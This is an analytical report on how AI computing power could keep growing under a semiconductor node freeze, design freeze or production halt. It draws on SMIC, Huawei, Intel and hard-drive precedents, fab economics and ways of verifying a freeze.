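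Nvidia raised its chips' peak speed per watt 3.75-fold in about three years without a full new process node. A factor of 2 came from halving the number of bits per value, so a developer who needs 8-bit precision gained much less.

### What a dollar buys

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that it has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

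The estimate covers 24 chips from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculated:

price-performance = total of (speed × bits per number × units sold) ÷ total of (price × units sold)

The formula multiplies speed by the length of the numbers, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the length of its numbers gets the same score. Epoch AI then fitted a steady growth rate to the 12 quarterly results. The actual growth was uneven, at only about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which price-performance roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The 49% is therefore an average over a single change of generation, and the pace of the next one could be different. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

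The estimate has other weaknesses. It uses peak speeds, which real software rarely reaches, and it counts chips when companies sell them, not when they start running. It also assigns most chips a single price for the whole period. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, whereas its Nvidia prices include Nvidia's profit. This is a large part of why Google's TPU v6e appears to offer almost six times as much computing per dollar as an H100.

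Most of the increase happened within one node family. H100s and the closely related H200s made up 86% of the tracked spending in the last quarter of 2023, and Blackwell chips made up 79% two years later. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the original Blackwell provided 1.76 times as much computing per dollar as an H100 at the end of 2025, and Blackwell Ultra provided 2.33 times as much.

Nvidia could more than double the speed of its product without doubling the price, even without cheaper transistors, because a second die adds only a few hundred dollars of silicon to a product that sells for tens of thousands. Under a node freeze, chip companies could keep adding dies until they ran into limits on packaging, power or fab capacity.

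### Which gains can designers repeat?

Shrinking number formats further can bring little more improvement. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would reach a single bit. Dally says chips can go well below four bits, and clever coding can even store a number in less than one bit on average, but he concedes that the easy steps are over. Designers could also store numbers as logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. At 4 bits, this only cuts the worst rounding error from 13% to 9%.

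The gain from complex instructions is nearly exhausted. Dally puts instruction overhead on current GPUs at about 11%, so eliminating it would save only about a tenth of the energy.

Sparsity has more potential. So far Nvidia has mainly exploited zeros in the weights, which stay fixed after training. Its 2026 generation, Rubin, can also skip values that the model calculates as it runs. Nvidia uses this in attention, where a model compares each piece of text with the others. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* notes that Rubin's headline speed of 50 petaflops depends on sparsity, so models without enough zeros will run more slowly.

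Rubin and Blackwell each have two compute dies of about the maximum size, but Rubin's denser process gives it 336 billion transistors, compared with Blackwell's 208 billion. Under a node freeze, Nvidia would have to add dies to get a similar increase, which would take more silicon and power.

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its external memory, limits how much faster arithmetic can help. To write each new token (a word or part of one), the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. For a model with 200 billion weights of 4 bits each, or 100 gigabytes in total, a Blackwell chip needs 12.5 milliseconds to read the weights but only 0.04 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. When a chip serves many users at once, they can share each read of the weights, but the chip still has to read each user's stored context separately. Memory bandwidth limits training less because training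 processes many tokens together.

Until 2023, memory bandwidth doubled only about every four years. From the H100 to Blackwell Ultra, bandwidth rose 2.4-fold, while peak speed in each chip's shortest number format rose 7.5-fold. Rubin's bandwidth is 22 terabytes per second, 2.8 times Blackwell's, largely because it uses a new generation of memory called HBM4. A node freeze that covered memory chips as well as processors could therefore slow inference more than one that covered processors alone.

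Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make AI chips about 10 times as efficient as they were in 2024. That is far less than the factor of 800 gained from number formats, instructions and sparsity over the previous 12 years. But the manufacturing processes on TSMC's roadmap would improve efficiency by only 15% to 18% a year, so they would take about 14 to 16 years to produce a tenfold gain.

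A tenfold gain in energy efficiency looks possible even on an old node. Nvidia's researchers built a test chip on TSMC's 5 nm process that does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, which is 6 to 11 times the B200's rating, depending on whether one counts sparsity. But the chip covers only 0.153 square millimetres, and it reached that efficiency at its lowest voltage, where circuits run slowly. A full GPU also has to supply data to thousands of times as much circuitry.

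Even under a design freeze, which would block all these gains, programmers could still make better use of existing chips. In the six months after the H100's first results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia's programmers made the same hardware 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

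## What happened when chip progress stalled or was blocked?

No government has tried a global hardware freeze. The nearest evidence comes from three episodes in which part of the computer industry stalled while the rest continued. Chinese chipmakers have worked without EUV machines since 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from delivering one. Intel spent years failing to replace its 14 nm process. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region with about a quarter of the world's hard drive manufacturing capacity.

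### SMIC without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nm compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. It was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022 and has improved the process twice since then. The latest version, N+3, went into production for Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip in 2025.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut that chip open and compared it with one from TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV. N+3 fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than N6's 107.7 million. TSMC began making N6 chips in 2020, so SMIC reached that density about five years later with worse tools.

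The finest lines on N+3 are too close together for a DUV machine to print directly. SMIC appears to print guide lines 128 nm apart, coat both sides of each with a thin film, and dissolve the guides, which leaves twice as many lines. A second round doubles the lines again, leaving them 32 nm apart. Each round adds cost and has to line up precisely with earlier steps. Tom's Hardware warns that yields can collapse once alignment errors in the wiring layers pass a certain size.

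N+3 is much less impressive on efficiency. Huawei's fastest phone core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster and draws 1 watt. The gap comes partly from Huawei's core design and partly from Apple's access to newer TSMC processes. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* also places N+3 well behind the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

SMIC still has some room to improve. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its next process, N+4, could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the same density as TSMC's N5. The process after that could reach 164 million if SMIC adds backside power. They expect each step to take longer and cost more than the last. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030.

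The controls have therefore slowed SMIC but have not frozen it at one node, because it can still develop new processes with the machines it has. It is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese foundry, Hua Hong, at the government's direction.

### Huawei's answer to weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak AI chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell GPUs. The comparison below comes from *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), except for Nvidia's speed, which comes from *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Tom's Hardware).

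| Measure | Huawei's system compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 5.3 times (384 against 72) |
| 16-bit speed | 1.7 times (300 petaflops against 180) |
| Speed per chip | 0.31 times |
| Memory capacity | 3.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.1 times |
| Power | 4.1 times |
| Power per unit of speed | 2.5 times |

Huawei's system fills 16 racks and sends data between them through 6,912 optical transceivers. Nvidia announced a similar design with 256 H100s in 2022 but never put it into production because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had more reason to accept those drawbacks because it couldn't get better chips and China has plenty of electricity. Since 2011, China has added about as much generating capacity as the whole US grid has.

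Peak speed is a poor measure of how well so many chips work together. Tom's Hardware reports Huawei's claim, based on its own measurements, that CloudMatrix produces more text per unit of peak speed than an Nvidia setup when running a large model. The evidence on training is less favorable to Huawei. Epoch AI says that DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and went back to Nvidia.

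The CloudMatrix comparison is also poor evidence of what China can manufacture. Patel and colleagues report that Samsung made the 910C's memory and TSMC made the vast majority of its processor dies, which Huawei obtained through another company despite US sanctions. According to The Decoder, Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies.

As that stockpile ran down, Huawei's chips got weaker by one important measure. Epoch AI rates the 910C at about 0.79 of an H100, but the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship for 2026, at only about 0.5. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each, compared with about 665 for the 910C's.

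Yield is the likely reason for the smaller dies. If 70% of SMIC's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work and defects are spread evenly, the yield for a 665-square-millimetre die would be 0.70^(665/137), or about 18%. At 400 square millimetres it would be about 35%. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so the 70% is an assumption, but larger dies have lower yields at any defect rate.

The 950 has one advantage over the 910C, support for shorter number formats. At 4 bits it reaches 2 petaflops, about a seventh the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra.

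### Memory was a tighter limit than the process

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far larger. Huawei's chips would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents.

The scarce part in China's AI chips is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM that sits beside the processor in most AI chips, rather than the processor itself. The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that Huawei needed at most 20,000 processor wafers a month from SMIC to make millions of dies, and forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026.

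Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory, probably the kind found in phones. Another 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and even that estimate may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that no Chinese manufacturer was producing HBM in volume by late November. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of HBM but hasn't named the supplier. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report that Huawei's next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

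To see how much each limit matters, Epoch AI estimated what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In 2026, Huawei would produce about 1/200 as much computing power as Nvidia, because Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. SMIC's less advanced process affects only the factor of 2.7. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times and the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, so the process will matter much more once China can make enough memory.

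Huawei may also improve its memory technology. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports a design with twice as many data connections in a given area as the HBM now in mass production. The design won't solve the supply problem until someone can manufacture it in volume.

Export controls have combined a weak node freeze with a partial production halt, and so far the production halt has hurt Huawei far more. A node freeze alone would leave memory factories running.

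Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, which would make the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, four times as fast as the 950. Over the same period, SMIC's transistor density should rise by only about 20%. That is 0.26 of a doubling, or 13% of the two doublings planned, so the rest has to come mainly from larger dies and more of them in each package.

Huawei may miss these targets, but recently it has been moving faster than planned. Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reports that the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, adds that the company admits it can't meet demand.

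After that, Huawei plans to stack one layer of logic on another. It says partial stacking made its 2026 phone chip 54% denser and cut power by 41%. AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and hotter, and Huawei doesn't expect to stack them until 2030.

None of this closes the gap with Nvidia, which is also enlarging its packages and stacking its chips, using denser processes. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.

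### Intel's years at 14 nm

Intel introduced its 14 nm process in 2014 and expected to replace it about two years later. For the next process, called 10 nm, it aimed to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area. It tried to do this without EUV, through repeated patterning of the kind SMIC now uses, while also changing the wiring metal and the position of the gate contacts. Too few of the chips worked. Intel shipped a small number of 10 nm laptop processors in 2018 and more from 2019, but its desktop processors stayed at 14 nm until late 2021.

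Intel's mainstream desktop chips kept getting faster from 2015 to 2020, while the company was still refining the same manufacturing process. Its best one in 2015, the Core i7-6700K, ran four cores at about 4.0 GHz under full load. The Core i9-10900K of 2020 had almost the same core design but ran ten cores at up to 4.9 GHz. Multiplying cores by clock speed (49 ÷ 16) makes it about three times as fast for work that divides evenly between cores. But it could draw up to 250 watts at full speed, while the older chip was rated at 91 watts. Most of the gain therefore came from using more silicon and more power.

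Some of it didn't need five years of engineering either. Intel kept its mainstream desktop chips at four cores for about a decade and added more only after AMD launched an eight-core rival in 2017.

Intel had more trouble improving the cores themselves, because it had designed the new ones for 10 nm. In 2021 it finally rebuilt one of these designs at 14 nm. Intel claimed up to 19% more work per clock cycle, but the new cores were bigger, and the top chip had eight instead of ten. A company that knew a node freeze was coming would presumably plan its designs around the process it had.

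Meanwhile, TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, and AMD, which had no fabs of its own, moved its processors to that process in 2019. AMD's largest server chip that year had 64 cores, while Intel's mainstream server chips had at most 28. In 2020 Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with its own designs, which TSMC made at 5 nm. Because buyers could get better processors elsewhere, the stall at the world's leading chipmaker did little to slow the industry.

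Intel later closed most of the technical gap. It began production with EUV in 2023, and by 2025 its 18A process matched the memory density of TSMC's N2. Intel's recovery depended on EUV machines that ASML had readied for mass production while Intel was stuck, with TSMC and Samsung as customers. In a global freeze, nobody would be doing that work.

### Hard drives after the Thai floods

The floods of October 2011 resemble a short, partial production halt. Western Digital restarted one plant in December, but others stayed shut until March 2012, and the industry's shipments didn't recover until September. Research continued, so one might expect prices to have returned quickly to their old trend.

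Gwern Branwen tracked drive prices in *Slowing Moore's Law*, which takes the earlier trend, known as Kryder's law, to be a halving of storage prices every 12 months. In March 2011, Branwen bought a 1.5-terabyte drive for $51. On that trend, a 3-terabyte drive should have cost about $50 a year later, but the cheapest one cost $200. By August 2012, the price had fallen to $150.

Branwen then made four predictions, assuming that prices would fall from this higher level at the old rate, with no catching up. The essay gives the outcomes in gigabytes per dollar, and the table converts them to the price of 3 terabytes.

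| Date | Predicted price of 3 terabytes | Actual price |
|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | $113 | $134 |
| August 2013 | $75 | $129 |
| March 2014 | $56 | $100 |
| August 2014 | $38 | $91 |

All four predictions were too optimistic. In August 2014 a dollar bought 33 gigabytes, only about 12% more than Branwen got for one before the floods.

The yearly halving was probably too steep a baseline, though. Backblaze, a backup company that buys drives in bulk, saw its cost per gigabyte fall by 45% in the two years to January 2011, or about 26% a year. At that rate, a $150 drive from August 2012 would have cost about $83 two years later, not far below the actual $91. So from mid-2012 prices seem to have fallen almost as fast as Backblaze was used to, but they never made up for the jump. Backblaze's cost per gigabyte took two years to return to its September 2011 level.

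The decline then slowed further, to 26% over the two years ending in January 2017, or about 14% a year. By then the factories had been running again for years, so the floods are a poor explanation.

Mergers are a better explanation. The industry had shrunk from scores of manufacturers to three, which had less reason to undercut each other. Seagate and Western Digital had both agreed to buy large rivals months before the floods, so the mergers would have happened anyway. Demand was also shifting from desktop computers and laptops to tablets, which don't use hard drives.

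Hard drive manufacturers were also approaching the limit of how small they could make a magnetic spot before heat corrupted the data, and the method meant to get around this took many more years to reach volume production. Backblaze's purchases fit this explanation. In 2011, 3-terabyte drives became cheaper per gigabyte than 2-terabyte ones within a few months. In 2017, 6-terabyte drives had been on sale for at least three years but still cost more per gigabyte than 4-terabyte ones.

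Branwen's data are good evidence that a production shock can raise prices for a couple of years. But at least three other things were slowing progress in hard drives at the same time, so the data only weakly support the claim that such a shock permanently slows a technology.

### Did gains continue, and did lost progress return?

Huawei and Intel both built faster systems while each was stuck near one process node. Most of the extra speed came from using more silicon and electricity, which a rich AI developer may be willing to buy. The hard-drive case isn't evidence on this question, because the floods stopped factories without affecting drive designs.

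Only Intel recovered its lost progress, and it could buy the equipment its rivals were already using. SMIC can't buy that equipment, and its transistor density has stayed at about half of TSMC's. Hard-drive makers never returned to their old trend. They had no competitor ahead of them to learn from, and in that respect their case is closer to a worldwide freeze than Intel's or SMIC's. But their market was shrinking, whereas AI chip companies have more orders than they can fill and would have a strong incentive to rebuild quickly once a freeze ended.

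Of the precedents for a freeze, China is the hardest to interpret because its AI developers have never had to rely on Chinese chips alone. In one forecast for 2026, legally imported Nvidia H200s supply about 60% of China's new AI computing power and Huawei's chips supply about a quarter. The progress of Chinese AI models is therefore weak evidence of what developers could do with frozen hardware.

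Chinese engineers have also learned from companies that were further ahead. Intel and TSMC showed that repeated patterning could work at these dimensions before SMIC tried it, and Nvidia showed that 4-bit arithmetic was worth building into a chip. In a worldwide node freeze, no company would be ahead to show which manufacturing processes work, although chip designers could still learn from each other.

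China's chipmakers also have a protected market and a government determined to catch up. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* that SMIC had record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion, with 90.8% of sales inside China. If every country had to stop at the same node, governments would have less reason to fund expensive ways around that limit.

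Huawei's situation has been worse than a node freeze would be in other ways too. Huawei has faced scarce memory, poor yields and immature software all at once. Nvidia would enter a node freeze with a process twice as dense as Huawei's, its usual memory suppliers and software that developers already know, so it would probably find further gains more easily than Huawei has.

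## Do costly fabs and slower progress make a freeze easier to impose?

About 20 companies could make the most advanced chips around 2001. Now only three can, because new fabs became so expensive that the others dropped out. Having so few companies helps most with a production halt, since outsiders can check whether a fab has shut. It helps less with a node freeze and hardly at all with a design freeze.

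### Rock's law and what fabs really cost

Rock's law is the observation that the cost of chipmaking tools doubles about every four years. It is named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel. People often apply it to whole fabs, and in the 2000s some put the doubling time at three years.

In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) wrote that a piece of equipment cost about $12,000 when Intel started in 1968. He expected a production tool to cost $12 million by about 1997, which meant a doubling every 2.9 years. Fabs then under construction would cost over $2 billion, and he expected work on the first $3 billion fab to start by 1998.

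The table compares reported fab costs, in each year's dollars, with a cost that doubles every four years from 1998. The 2016 figure comes from Cross's Economist article *Double, double, toil and trouble*, the 2026 figure from the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), and the others from *Slowing Moore's Law*.

| Year | Reported cost of a leading-edge fab | Cost if it had doubled every four years |
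|---|---|---|
| 1998 | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2004 | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| 2007 | $3 billion | $7 billion |
| 2010 | $5 billion | $12 billion |
| 2012 | $9.3 billion (TSMC's Fab 15) | $17 billion |
| 2016 | $7 billion | $34 billion |
| 2017 | $10–12 billion (for 7 nm) | $40 billion |
| 2026 | $10–20 billion | $192 billion |

The figures are uneven, partly because fabs differ in size. Overall, the cost of a fab has doubled about every 7 to 10 years, and some of that is inflation. Moore's figures for the 1990s are higher than the table's, so the cost may have grown even more slowly.

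Rock's law overestimated fab costs because tools became faster as well as more expensive. It implied that a fab would cost $10 billion in 2003, but the research firm VLSI Research put the cost at $2 billion, the same as in the late 1990s. Tools that processed 20 wafers an hour in the early 1990s could process 40 to 50 by then. If a machine costs twice as much but works twice as fast, a fab needs half as many for the same output, so equipping it costs no more. Growth in tool prices has also slowed. A High-NA lithography machine costs more than $400 million, about 33 times Moore's $12 million, so the price has doubled roughly every six years.

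Later forecasts were more accurate. In 2016 the head of the consultancy IBS predicted that a fab for 5 nm chips could cost over $16 billion, and in 2017 the head of GlobalFoundries estimated $14 billion to $18 billion. Both figures are within the 2026 range. Gwern Branwen thought a fab might pass $100 billion, adjusted for inflation, in the 2020s or 2030s. But if costs keep rising at their pace since 1998, a $20 billion fab would not reach $100 billion until the 2040s, even before adjusting for inflation.

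TSMC's current plans suggest a cost per plant slightly above the 2026 range. In its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC added $100 billion to its investment in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion. Chief executive C. C. Wei said the additional money would probably pay for four or more plants, including some for packaging. That works out to at most about $25 billion per plant.

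### Fewer companies, more investment

Moore worried that money would limit the industry before physics did. Chip sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986 and were on course to reach 1% by 2005 and 10% by 2025. Sales growth had to slow, but the cost of fabs kept rising. He concluded that finance would increasingly control the pace of progress.

By the mid-2010s, costly fabs and slower progress did seem to make a freeze easier to impose. Cross reports that Intel's revenue in 2015 was only 2% higher than in 2011. Intel had also stopped work on a new fab in Arizona in 2014, after spending about $1 billion on it. Other companies stopped moving to smaller transistors. *Slowing Moore's Law* gives a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers at 130 nm but only five at 22 or 20 nm. The Hoover Institution (2023) found that only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips below 10 nm at commercial scale.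 SMIC now makes 7 nm chips too, but it is years behind.

TSMC is by far the largest of the three. It made 90% of the world's advanced chips in 2024, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026).

AI has since removed the shortage of money. TSMC (2026) reports capital spending of $40.9 billion in 2025. In July 2026 it raised that year's budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that it kept the new figure in October. For 2027, analysts forecast $75 billion on average, and the bank UBS forecasts $90 billion. Bits&Chips' *The wars at the leading edge have begun* describes an earlier TSMC plan to spend $100 billion over three years, including research. It also cites a forecast that only Samsung could keep up with TSMC, though Intel has continued to compete.

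TSMC can afford this because its sales are growing almost as fast as its spending. By its own forecasts, its 2026 revenue will be about $176 billion, and it is investing about 35% of that, compared with about 33% in 2025. In the third quarter, 68% of revenue came from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that without AI, economics would have limited leading-edge chipmaking much more severely.

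Rising costs pushed most companies out of making the most advanced chips, but AI customers now pay for the remaining ones to expand. That plausibly weakens the hope that rising costs will make a freeze unnecessary. Governments would also be trying to stop a growing industry, so they would face stronger opposition than in 2015 and probably have to pay more compensation.

### Why production stays in large plants

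Branwen argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) that states could regulate chip progress because so few fabs support it. The essay discusses how governments could delay brain emulation (software copies of human brains), which would need enormous computing power. Slower hardware would make researchers more likely to build AI from scratch first. Today's advocates of a freeze have a different aim, since they want to delay that kind of AI as well, but the reasoning about fabs is still relevant.

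Branwen compares the industry to a bow tie. A huge range of skills, tools and materials goes in on one side, a great many products come out on the other, and everything passes through a small knot of fabs in the middle. Regulators who control the fabs have much less need to control the rest.

Branwen argues that economies of scale are far too strong for regulation to scatter chip production among many small plants, which would be harder to watch. That could happen if large fabs made chips only slightly more cheaply than small ones. Large fabs have an advantage partly because a fab can't buy a fraction of a machine. A plant that uses a $200 million EUV machine at a tenth of its capacity pays ten times as much for it per wafer as a plant that uses it fully.

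Branwen puts more weight on the experience curve, the tendency of costs to fall by a steady percentage each time a manufacturer's total past output doubles. Suppose that percentage is 20%. A newcomer that has made 1/32 as many chips as the leader is five doublings behind, so its costs are about three times as high (1 ÷ 0.8⁵). Moving production to small fabs would therefore raise prices and slow progress, which is what the regulators wanted.

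Since 2012 the number of companies at the leading edge has fallen from five to three, which fits the argument, but their plants have spread to more countries. TSMC is building advanced fabs in Arizona and Japan as well as Taiwan, and 张 reports that it is also looking at sites in Texas. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by about 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points in later years. With a margin of 66%, it can easily absorb that. Economies of scale favor large plants but don't require them all to be in one place, and a freeze would also need the cooperation of each new host country's government.

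Branwen also argues that Moore's law's long run doesn't show it is unstoppable, since no government has seriously tried to stop it and the United States subsidised it heavily during the Cold War. States have sometimes given up useful technologies, as when Ming China ended its great ocean voyages and Tokugawa Japan suppressed firearms. These examples are weak support for a worldwide freeze, because the rest of the world kept developing ships and guns, and both countries later faced foreign fleets with much better ones.

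Branwen acknowledges that a freeze would also do serious harm. It would keep computing more expensive than it would otherwise be, which would especially hurt poor countries and makers of cheap devices. Slower economic growth would also cause deaths.

### What becomes easier

Only three companies are at the leading edge, so the governments that matter most to a freeze are those of Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, plus China because of SMIC. A few more matter because they are home to equipment suppliers, such as the Netherlands. That is a short list for an arms-control agreement, but it would have to cover all of them. Communications of the ACM quotes Paolo Gargini, who led the industry's technology roadmap, as saying that two suppliers are enough to sustain competition. If TSMC stopped alone, its customers would move to Samsung and Intel as fast as they could build capacity.

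Manufacturers would also lose less from a freeze than they once would have. TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* reports that TSMC cut its target for the 3 nm node to a 1.6-fold gain in logic density, whereas earlier nodes had usually doubled it. Memory density would rise less than 1.3-fold. The gains from N2, TSMC's 2 nm node, are smaller still.

TSMC doesn't need a new node to keep growing. In the third quarter of 2026, N2 made up only 8% of its wafer revenue, while the 3 nm, 5 nm and 7 nm nodes together made up 71%. A node freeze at N2 would leave all of this business in place. TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a node once it reached its target, but it is now building several more fabs for 3 nm, which it introduced around the start of 2023.

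Chipmakers are also used to waiting longer between nodes. Intel once shrank its transistors one year and introduced a new design the next, a cycle it called "tick-tock". By 2016, analysts thought the cycle had become "tick-tock-tock", with an extra year of design changes. TSMC now takes almost three years to move from one full node to the next, so a three-year freeze would delay the industry by about one generation.

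The timing of a freeze would affect how strongly companies resisted it. A node takes five to seven years to reach full production, so TSMC has already spent much of the money for A14, but far less for whatever comes after A14 and its variants. A freeze that started with that later node would be easier to negotiate, but it would allow every process TSMC has announced up to 2029.

### What becomes harder

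Slower progress at the frontier makes it easier for other countries to produce adequate chips. When TSMC was increasing logic density by about 44% a year, its chips had more than six times the density of those from a company five years behind (1.44⁵ ≈ 6.2). At the 7% a year expected from N2 to A14, they would have only 1.4 times the density.

So far this has helped followers less than the arithmetic would lead one to expect, because they can slow down too, as SMIC has for lack of EUV machines. Newcomers also need experience, which they can't buy quickly. Wei said in July that government support is welcome but that technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust matter more.

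Elon Musk's planned Terafab is a current example of how a wealthy newcomer might end up relying on the company it set out to compete with. 张 reports that TSMC is discussing whether it could use Terafab's capacity, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to run the plant.

A state, though, can afford a fab. The Manhattan Project cost $25 billion to $30 billion in 2012 dollars, which is more than a leading-edge fab costs today. If a few countries imposed a freeze on the rest, those countries would have a strong reason to pay for their own fabs. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* makes this point about US export controls, which cut Chinese companies off from foreign suppliers and so gave them an incentive to develop their own.

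These countries wouldn't need the newest process either. CSET's *AI Chips* warned in 2020 that running AI on older AI chips or general-purpose ones could cost tens to thousands of times as much. Much of that extra cost comes from the chips' designs, and a country can manufacture a modern AI design on an old process. A14 will be only about four times as energy-efficient as N7, so a government willing to pay for more electricity and silicon could still build useful AI chips at 7 nm. A treaty that covered only the three leading companies would miss these chips.

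TSMC is the company whose participation in a node freeze matters most, and it would have the strongest commercial reason to refuse. It earns high margins partly because its processes are better than its rivals'. A freeze would give Samsung and Intel time to catch up, so they might welcome one.

### Which kinds of freeze benefit

Expensive fabs help a production halt most, because they are very large and hard to hide. Branwen mentions one that draws 55 to 65 megawatts, as much as a small city, and Intel expected its Arizona fab to take 10.5 million hours of work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that the cost and size of fabs make a worldwide halt feasible. The authors rate how ready the technology is for each task a halt might involve:

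| Task | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Detecting the construction of new fabs | High |
| Verifying that a fab has shut down | High |
| Inspecting fabs that are still running | Medium |
| Restricting equipment and materials | Medium |

The difference between the second and third rows matters because the same fabs make chips for AI and for phones. Satellite images and electricity use can show that a fab is running, but not which chips it makes. Governments could shut every advanced fab, which would be easy to verify but would also stop the supply of new phone and laptop processors. Stopping only AI chips would require inspectors inside the fabs.

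Slow scaling does little to make a production halt cheaper, because a halt gives up all new AI chips, not just better ones. The AI boom has made a halt much more expensive. High-performance computing now brings TSMC about $32 billion a quarter. The number of plants that would have to shut is also growing. Barnett and colleagues referred to "dozens" of advanced fabs in 2025, and TSMC alone now has nearly 20 plants under construction, including packaging plants.

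The cost of developing a process matters more for a node freeze than the cost of building a fab. Only three companies can introduce a new leading-edge node, and each has to work with equipment suppliers and customers for years beforehand, so a new node would be hard to keep secret. Slower progress also makes a node freeze easier to impose, because the companies would give up less under a freeze and could save money on research.

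Checking which node a fab uses is harder than counting fabs. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips and moves work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines, so a list of a fab's machines isn't enough to identify its node. Public data wouldn't help much. In one OECD example, one commercial database records a fab as 40 nm, while another records the same fab as running four nodes, from 40 nm to 130 nm.

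Inspectors could instead buy finished chips and measure them, as analysts did with SMIC's N+3. This would probably catch a company that sold chips from a banned node, because the company would need many customers to recover its costs, but not a government that kept all the chips in its own data centres.

Expensive fabs do little to make a freeze on chip design easier to impose. A 2012 estimate put the cost of designing a complex 14 nm chip at $200 million to $500 million, a small fraction of the cost of a fab. Designers work in ordinary offices, and a better design doesn't need a new fab. For example, inspectors who looked only at the process used to make Nvidia's chips would have seen little change between Hopper and Blackwell.

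Slower scaling may even make a design freeze harder, because it gives companies more reason to invest in design. When transistors improved quickly, a designer could wait two years and get a faster chip. Bob Colwell, who helped design Intel's Pentium chips, told Cross that hardware built for a specific kind of mathematics could be 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a general-purpose chip. AI chips already have much of that speedup, but their designers would still gain more from better designs than from the next node.

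Even so, every new design has to be made in a fab and needs its own set of masks. Barnett and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check that fabs make only authorised designs. Because there are so few advanced fabs, inspectors could probably compare each mask set with a register of authorised designs. Deciding what to allow on the register would be difficult, because a company could present a better AI chip as a graphics or networking chip, or as a minor correction to an existing design.

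## If transistor scaling ended on its own, how fast would AI computing power still grow?

If manufacturers never introduced another process node, the total computing power of the AI chips they sell would probably still double every 10 or 11 months, compared with every 9 months now. This is because buyers spend more each year and designers can improve chips without better transistors. That pace would last only while spending kept rising, and buyers are starting to run short of cash, memory and electricity.

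### Separating spending from better chips

Growth in AI computing power has two parts:

growth in computing power sold = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while price-performance, the computing power each dollar buys, is growing 1.49-fold. Dividing the first by the second shows that spending is growing about 1.7-fold a year. Counted in doublings, spending accounts for slightly more than half of the growth in computing power.

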